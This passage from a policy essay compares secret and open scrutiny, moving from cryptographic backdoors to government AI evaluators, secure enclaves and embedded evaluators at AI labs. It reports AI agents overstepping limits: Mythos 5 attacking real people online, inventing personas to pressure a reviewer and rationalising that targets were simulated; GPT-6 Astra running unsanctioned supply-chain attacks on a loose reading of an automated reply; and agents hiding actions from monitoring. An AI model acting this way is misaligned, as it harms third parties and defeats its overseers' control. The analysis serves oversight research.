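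The method uses points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. In each round, the generator multiplies both by a secret number s. It releases most of the digits of sQ as its random output and uses sP to set the next secret number.

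Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can recover sQ from an output by guessing the 16 bits that the standard hid, which means trying at most 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number and all its later output. Whoever chose the points could easily have kept d, and nobody else could tell whether they had.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of having kept d. Many cryptographers avoided the generator, which was also slow, but NIST left it in the standard. The security company RSA kept it as the default in a widely sold software library.

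In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST promptly advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator its default, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. Emails released later show that a NIST cryptographer asked in 2004 where Q came from. He learned that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it and did not want this discussed in public.

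Public review worked as a technical check, because two researchers outside government identified the danger within about a year of publication. But they could only show that a back door was possible, and it took a leak of secret documents to make NIST act.

### When secret researchers were ahead

Secret researchers have also beaten academics to major discoveries, several of them at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

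| Discovery | In secret | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical system, now known as RSA | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
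| Differential cryptanalysis, which studies how differences between messages pass through a cipher | IBM, by 1974; also known to the NSA | Biham and Shamir, 1990 |

The last of these affected DES, which IBM designed in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. Outsiders wrongly suspected that the unexplained tables of numbers inside the cipher hid a back door. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, disclosed that the designers had chosen the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, a technique that academics would not discover for another 16 years. The designers had kept quiet at the NSA's request because the technique would work against many other ciphers.

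The critics were right about the key length of DES. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that its 56-bit keys were too short, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. DES also turned out to be weaker against linear cryptanalysis, another technique, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993 and which the designers of DES had apparently not prepared for.

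GCHQ made little use of its discoveries and did not announce them until 1997. Academics and companies used the public versions to build much of the security of online commerce. Ellis told Diffie that the outsiders had done more with the idea than GCHQ had.

Frontier labs probably have a similar head start in studying their own models. An insider who dismisses an outside worry may have good unpublished reasons, as IBM did. Outsiders cannot tell that insider from one who is mistaken, at least until somebody publishes the reasons.

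### The A-12 and bad news

In January 1988 the US Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers. Under the contract, the companies would bear any costs above a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The A-12 was a special access programme, so even people with clearances needed separate permission to see its documents. Congress was uneasy about the secrecy and, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989), had required the Pentagon to send it cost reports on the plane.

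Wayne Abba was the Pentagon's senior analyst of contract performance. His office routinely checked large contracts and often noticed overruns before the armed services admitted them. But in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) he says classification kept his office from routinely overseeing the A-12 contract.

The head of the office, Gary Christle, first saw the A-12's cost reports in late March 1990, during a wider review of aircraft. He compared them with those of earlier planes. Within a day or two he concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

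John Betti, the Pentagon's head of procurement, heard this on April 4. He trusted the assurances of the Navy and the contractors instead, partly because he saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the programme because the security rules had kept him out. On April 26 Defence Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the programme was in good shape. Five weeks later the contractors admitted that they could not meet the price, schedule or some of the specifications. Cheney had the contract cancelled in January 1991, after the government had spent about $3 billion, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

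Secrecy was only part of the A-12 programme's trouble. The Navy's official inquiry found that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had operated them properly. Some people with access had already warned of a cost overrun. *How the A-12 Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) recounts that in 1989 a Navy analyst predicted an overrun of up to $200 million, and that in October of that year the Pentagon comptroller's staff predicted one of $500 million. The programme manager gave his superiors a lower figure than the Navy analyst's, and officials shelved the comptroller's forecast.

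In May 1990 the programme manager wanted to give the Navy's head of procurement a frank briefing. An admiral told him to cut it to two pages. Somebody then cut it to one, and the admiral told the manager not to bring it at all. The admiral had reportedly said that he would not take a problem to his superior without a solution.

The C-17, an unclassified transport plane that McDonnell Douglas was also building, passed the same 1990 review and had similar trouble. It ran more than $1 billion over its ceiling, and in 1993 the defence secretary removed the general who had managed it. So openness does not guarantee that senior officials will hear bad news. With the A-12, though, secrecy kept out the office best placed to spot the overrun and then gave Betti a reason to distrust that office's estimate.

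The security rules also gave the contractors some power over their overseers. When Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in January 1990, they had to hand over their notes for a security check. One set went missing, and the company later concluded that it contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that let a contractor control the notes of officials checking its work. OpenAI had comparable power over the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack. The Navy inquiry recommended fixing the gaps in oversight that security rules had caused and giving programme managers better incentives to report risks honestly.

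### What carries over to AI models

A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can prove it, because others can run the attack and check whether it recovers the key faster than trying every key. NIST could play down Blaze's result but could not deny it. Misalignment is not defined as precisely. When a model gives alarming answers to carefully chosen questions, its developer can argue that the questions were strange or that the model was playing a part. Betti disregarded an expert's estimate even though it was in dollars, so a busy lab leader could probably disregard a more ambiguous finding about misalignment.

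A review of an AI model could have the same limits as the Skipjack review. Reviewers might correctly find that the model behaves well in their tests but miss a fault in the system around it, such as monitoring that the model can evade. A review of OpenAI's agents alone, for example, might not have covered the flawed test they were taking when they attacked Hugging Face.

Researchers working in the open also had more time to study ciphers than they have to study AI models. Skipjack did not change between the secret review of 1993 and the academic attacks of 1998, so every result applied to the same cipher. Labs replace their models much sooner, although some findings, such as emergent misalignment, apply to many models.

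A lab would also lose much more by publishing than the government would have. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that remain secure when an enemy knows everything except the key, and Brickell and colleagues believed that Skipjack met this standard. The government kept Skipjack secret because it did not want to reveal NSA design techniques or let companies build compatible devices without the escrow. A lab that publishes its weights gives away the model itself. But Blaze needed only a device he could query, some information about the system and permission to publish, and a lab could offer outsiders the same without handing over its weights.

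## Government evaluators as a substitute for open scrutiny

A locked-down lab could keep out university researchers and still admit government evaluators, which are state bodies that test AI models. These bodies can employ people with security clearances, so a lab might show them things it would never show an independent researcher. If they found misalignment as often as outsiders do, and told someone able to act on it, lockdown would do much less harm than critics fear.

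Three bodies do most government evaluation of frontier AI or have the power to do it: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union's AI Office. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Of the three, only the AI Office has binding powers over AI companies.

### From agreement to report

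In Britain and the United States, government evaluators test models under voluntary agreements with companies. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that in May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, where staff could use secret intelligence about real threats.

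The company then gives the evaluator access to a model, often with some safeguards removed, because a filter that blocks hacking requests, for example, would hide what the model can do or would try to do. Evaluators get more access than ordinary customers, but they may not have it for long. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A short visit limits how often government evaluators can repeat a test, so they may miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a hundred runs on average has about a 33% chance of appearing in 40 runs and about a 98% chance in 400.

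The company and the government usually learn the results before the public does. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the British prime minister saw AISI's December 2026 findings on two OpenAI models before AISI published them. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but did not publish its findings until September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

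Neither AISI nor the American centre can delay a release. A government may have other ways to do so, such as the export controls that the United States used against Anthropic in June, but trade law imposes no general duty on it to act on an evaluator's findings.

### The European powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself, including its source code. It can have independent experts evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble lists problems of control and "alignment with human intent" among the risks.

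| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Companies must provide it when the Commission lawfully demands it |
| Power over releases | None | None of its own | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| Main weakness under lockdown | Depends on American companies and the US government | Small, and close to the White House | Little reach before a model enters the European market |

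The Commission has been able to enforce these rules on general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, so there is little record to judge. The law mostly does not cover research and development until a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A lab could therefore use a misaligned model internally for months before the AI Office had much power over it, and a classified American project might never come under the Act.

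### AISI's July incident

AISI has shown, partly by accident, that a government evaluator can find misalignment. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents attempt hacking challenges. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

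| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the reviewer, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

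The 9 cases in 43 runs are not a reliable measure of how often Mythos 5 does this, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions from AISI also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds, and AISI had not told the agents to stay off the rest of the internet. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

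The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of seeing the alert. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

AISI's errors were similar to those OpenAI had made before the Hugging Face attack that same month, so a government evaluator can make the same mistakes as a lab. However, AISI published an account of its failings within weeks and said it would work with METR on an independent review. A secret evaluator could have had the same accident without other evaluators learning from it.

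### Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real

An obvious defence of Mythos 5 is that it believed the people it was deceiving were part of the test. To examine this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm.

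Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI changed the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model's mistaken arguments all favored the convenient conclusion that its targets were simulated.

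In these later experiments the targets were simulated, so Mythos 5 was often right, but for bad reasons. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the original incident, which involved real people. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to suspect a simulation. They found similar problems in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

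AISI investigated why the model behaved as it did, as well as what it could do. A locked-down lab would need this kind of work from a government evaluator. AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic also did its own analysis. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but outsiders would need access to those systems to check.

### Testing Astra before its release

AISI used what it had learned in July to test GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute used Petri, the automated testing tool from the *AuditBench* experiment, to simulate everything the model did, so Astra could attack what looked like outside software projects without affecting real ones. AISI again switched off the filters against hacking.

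According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope. After that, Astra attacked outside targets less consistently but still occasionally completed an attack.

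Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model that asks first may be easier to supervise, but only if a person is there to answer.

OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, so these percentages do not measure how often the public version of Astra would attack anyone. Astra might also have acted differently if it detected it was in a simulation. The comparison between models is more informative because AISI tested all three in simulations, though one model may detect a simulation more readily than another.

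AISI knew to look for this failure because Mythos 5 had already shown it. AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has displayed remains an "urgent and open technical question". Emergent misalignment was one such failure, and the researchers who discovered it were free to follow up an odd result. A government team with a list of tests and a few days before a release has less chance to follow up odd results.

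### The American centre

The American centre could in principle examine a secret US project more easily than AISI could, because its staff work for the US government. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a very small and unsettled organisation. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director.

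The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

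These accounts rely mostly on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. Some people think the change could help by giving the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A warning about a misaligned model would also reach the president more directly.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The Associated Press reports no case of this, but with publication stopped, outsiders would be unlikely to notice one. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Officials who want American companies to stay ahead could receive evidence for slowing them down without outsiders knowing.

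### British testers and American permission

AISI is less subject to White House influence, but it depends on American companies for access to the models it most needs to test. Business Standard reported that Anthropic gave no explanation when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads. Politico's report came two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

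The official reason was that the United States wanted to make sure American models were secure before sharing them with partners. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A government can reasonably want to know what a powerful hacking model can do before another state receives it. The request was only for a delay, but a delay can have the same effect as a ban when evaluators have only days before a release.

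British officials played down the dispute and said the two governments were working closely together. There is now some evidence that AISI has regained the early access the British government promised in October. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. AISI may still have had to wait for American officials to finish with it.

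Access therefore recovered within about two months, at least for OpenAI's models. The episode still shows that the US government could easily remove AISI from the process without changing any law. Under full lockdown, the government would have a stronger reason to do so, since most of AISI's staff are not American. A treaty or an intelligence-sharing agreement might protect their access, but a voluntary agreement with a company would not.

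### What state expertise adds

As a government evaluator, AISI could get help with its latest tests from security specialists whom few universities could call on. AISI and SpecterOps, an American security firm, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped review the network's security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

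The work took five months, and the first new models to attempt the network defeated it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the tests to last much longer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

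The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 12 such runs would cost roughly $2,000, a small expense for an evaluator. It is much harder to find people with the skill to design a hard test and replace it when a model beats it, so the American centre's small budget is a serious limitation.

AISI turned the internet off for these tests, a change from its practice in July. But a network misconfiguration initially gave the models more access than AISI intended. AISI disclosed the error, so other researchers can account for it when interpreting the results.

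Secret knowledge is most useful for judging misuse. An intelligence agency may know which hacking techniques its enemies lack, or which step in making a weapon is hardest for them. There is no obvious equivalent for misalignment. A secret agency could conceivably get ahead in misalignment research, as GCHQ was once years ahead of academics in cryptography. But much of the known expertise is in the labs, universities and small non-profits.

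The American agreements emphasise national security, and AISI found Mythos 5's misconduct during a test of hacking skill. Hacking tests can reveal a model that breaks rules to finish a task, but they are less likely to reveal one that gives its developers subtly bad advice about safety research, or one that behaves well until it has more power. The Mythos investigation shows that AISI also employs people who study alignment, so a government could correct this bias towards security by funding more of their work.

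Even a much larger evaluator would be a single institution, with its own habits and superiors. If the same government ran the AI project and the evaluator, one minister could order the project to continue and the evaluator to keep quiet. AISI is most useful as a check when it publishes, because researchers elsewhere can then challenge its methods and look for the same failure in other models. A confidential report can still lead a developer to fix a model, but it cannot prompt outside researchers to check others.

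### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

Some of these weaknesses come from the law. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed changing it to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models to technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to cover loss of control as well as hacking and biological weapons.

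He went further on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who work inside the labs
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement
- pacing the frontier, which means controlling how fast the most capable models advance

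Government agencies or organisations they license would carry out compulsory testing, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Under the process described in ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, a company would assess safety, alignment and security before training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, and would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The authorities could block a release or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

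The requirement to assess models before internal deployment is the most important one for lockdown, because AISI and the American centre mainly test models before release, when a developer may already have been using them for months. The waiting period could also give evaluators far longer than the few days they sometimes get now. Anthropic has begun a voluntary waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days.

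Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules. Critics object that strict regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. Anthropic could pay for audits more easily than a new competitor could. Its handling of Mythos 5.1 is also a reason to want binding rules, although an American law could require American tests without including British evaluators.

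Mandatory testing would also not help much if the evaluator could not keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal for mandatory tests, points out that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to assess every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, relying on government assessments might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

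Government evaluators' independence would depend on who controlled their agency. If the American centre gained the power to block releases while its staff reported to the White House, the president's aides could use that power to punish one company or excuse another. A law could reduce this danger by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the agency to publish the reasons for its decisions and a redacted version of its findings.

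Congress may soon consider the idea more seriously. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House might resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. President Trump has rejected calls for AI regulation, and overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

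## Secure enclaves and evaluators placed inside labs

Even if the law required labs to accept outside testing, they would still worry about what the testers might take. Some engineers think hardware can solve much of this problem. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment where an outsider can run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it. Labs have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, who have continuing access to their models, staff and records. An enclave protects secrets better, but an embedded evaluator can learn things that no prearranged test would show.

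### How an enclave evaluation works

Outside testing usually puts one side's secrets at risk. If the developer sends its model to the examiner, it may lose control of the weights. If the examiner sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them and train its next model to answer them. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in 2025 that effective outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", and that existing methods protect examiners especially poorly.

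An enclave uses a processor that encrypts the memory it works on, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read that memory. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor, which uses the key to sign a report of the software it is running. Both sides can check this report, a step called attestation, to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed on.

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing private data, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe roughly these steps:

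1. The developer puts its model on its own server, and the examiner does the same with its private test questions. Each also supplies an invented stand-in with the same format.
2. A researcher writes a test program using only the stand-ins, and adds rules for what the program may use and who may see the results.
3. Both organisations read the program and sign it. They can also check the attestation for themselves.
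4. The real model and questions travel, encrypted, into the enclave, which runs the program.
5. The results go only to the people named in the rules. The enclave then shuts down and erases what is left.

The trial used no secret material. GPT-2, an old and openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the program, even though they were all on the same call. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the graphics chips themselves, but they did not measure it.

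So the main burden was reaching agreement, which has to be done again whenever the examiner changes the test. Twenty rounds at that pace would take about nine hours of discussion. A lab with a model to protect would presumably read the code more carefully than Anthropic needed to for GPT-2. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) therefore argues that routine outside scrutiny needs simpler procedures as well as technology that works at scale.

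OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later trial with real secrets, in which Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. The groups were AVERI, an American institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. They used unpublished questions and never saw the weights, while Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can protect real secrets from each other, but Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that the public could already use, not the kind of unreleased model that lockdown would hide.

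NIST, the US government agency that houses the American testing centre, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### What each side must still trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the attestation service. In the 2024 trial, Nvidia and Microsoft ran that service. Trask and colleagues say neither side has to trust the machine's owner.

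Someone with physical access to a server may be able to fake its attestation. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, attached between a server's processor and its memory. The device let them recover secret keys and fake attestation, including for servers with Nvidia's AI chips. Under lockdown the enclave would probably be in the lab's own data centre, so the company being examined would have the best opportunity to cheat.

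The developer has to be sure that the test program's results don't leak secrets. Limiting the size of the results protects weights quite well. A thousand four-byte scores take up four kilobytes, which is a tiny fraction of a frontier model's weights but enough for several paragraphs of text that could describe a valuable training method. Enclaves therefore protect weights much better than they protect algorithmic secrets. In the 2024 trial, the outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a lab would want to hide.

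Frontier models are larger and run on many chips at once, which adds a risk because the timing of messages between the chips might reveal something about how a model works. Trask and colleagues list this as a problem for future research. Their setup also required both organisations to open a route through their firewalls. A lab that kept its weights on an isolated network could not do this. It would have to put the enclave inside that network and have somebody carry the tests in and the results out.

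Attestation can show that the agreed program ran on a particular file of weights, but not that the lab uses the same file for its daily work, so a lab could submit an earlier or better-behaved version. To rule this out, someone would have to compare the tested file with the lab's deployment records, which is easier for an evaluator working inside the lab. An enclave also cannot stop a model from recognising a test and behaving well until it ends.

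### Which research fits an enclave

An enclave suits research in which the examiner knows the question in advance.

| Research | Fit | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tests for deception or rule-breaking | Good | Both sides can agree on the questions' format and the scores to release |
| Measuring a known pattern in the model's internal activity | Good | The program reads the activity inside the enclave and releases only a number |
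| Counting a known kind of example in the training data | Good in principle | The count can leave without the data |
| Retraining the model | Awkward | It takes more computing and usually several attempts |
| Reading answers and following up odd ones | Poor | The odd answers may never leave the enclave |
| Finding the cause of an incident | Poor | The investigator needs staff and records that nobody thought to include |

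Secure enclaves are particularly useful for measuring a model's internal activity. The researchers who rebuilt Anthropic's auditing game found a pattern in this activity that appeared when their model exploited a bias. A lab could let outsiders run such a measurement on a secret model without showing them its internal workings. Letting them search the training data may be even more valuable, since training data seems to have helped auditors more than weights did.

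Emergent misalignment would have been much harder to find this way. If the agreed program had reported only how often GPT-4o wrote insecure code, the model's disturbing answers to other questions would have stayed in the enclave. If the researchers had noticed something odd, they would have needed new approval for every follow-up.

An automated investigator might reduce the problem. The lab could approve an AI agent once, let it question the model freely inside the enclave, as the agent in *AuditBench* did in the open, and release only its conclusions. But the lab would have to check a free-form report for secrets, and the examiner would have to rely on the agent's judgment. The agents that helped METR and Redwood with the Hugging Face records made mistakes that the investigators missed at first and caught later because they could go back to the records.

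### The promise of employee-level access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even thorough testing of a finished model comes too late for some failures. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model still used only inside the lab might also interfere with the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Outsiders can judge these procedures only if they can watch the lab at work.

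On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

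These terms would be better than those evaluators had before. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Separately from their Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood tried out an embedded evaluation at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Both researchers had escorts and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

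The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

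The trial supports embedding evaluators, since a tester who could only query the model would have been unlikely to find a gap in OpenAI's monitoring code. But readers outside the company cannot tell how serious the findings were.

### What the labs had agreed to by late November

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The evaluators are supposed to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and uses its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a lab should be its embedded evaluator. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits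 that would use their own money.

In early October the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still unsettled. Reuters reported that as late as October 5 both labs wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. New evaluators therefore do not get what Amodei promised, at least at first.

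OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main limits |
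| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Anthropic pays its parent company and does other business with it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
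| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI is providing Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests, but it is less clear who pays the assessors' other costs. The reported terms don't allow any of the five to stop a training run or delay a release.

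Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look at training, evaluations and internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the team can query intermediate versions of models and read the reasoning and rewards recorded during training. This is much more than a customer can see, and it bears on why training produced agents that would attack someone, which the Hugging Face investigators could not determine. OpenAI can withhold information that is hard to supply, sensitive for security or commercially valuable, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad.

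Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rights improve on the summer trial because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

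Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern about a model privately with the evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might contain early warnings like the ones OpenAI misread before the Hugging Face attack.

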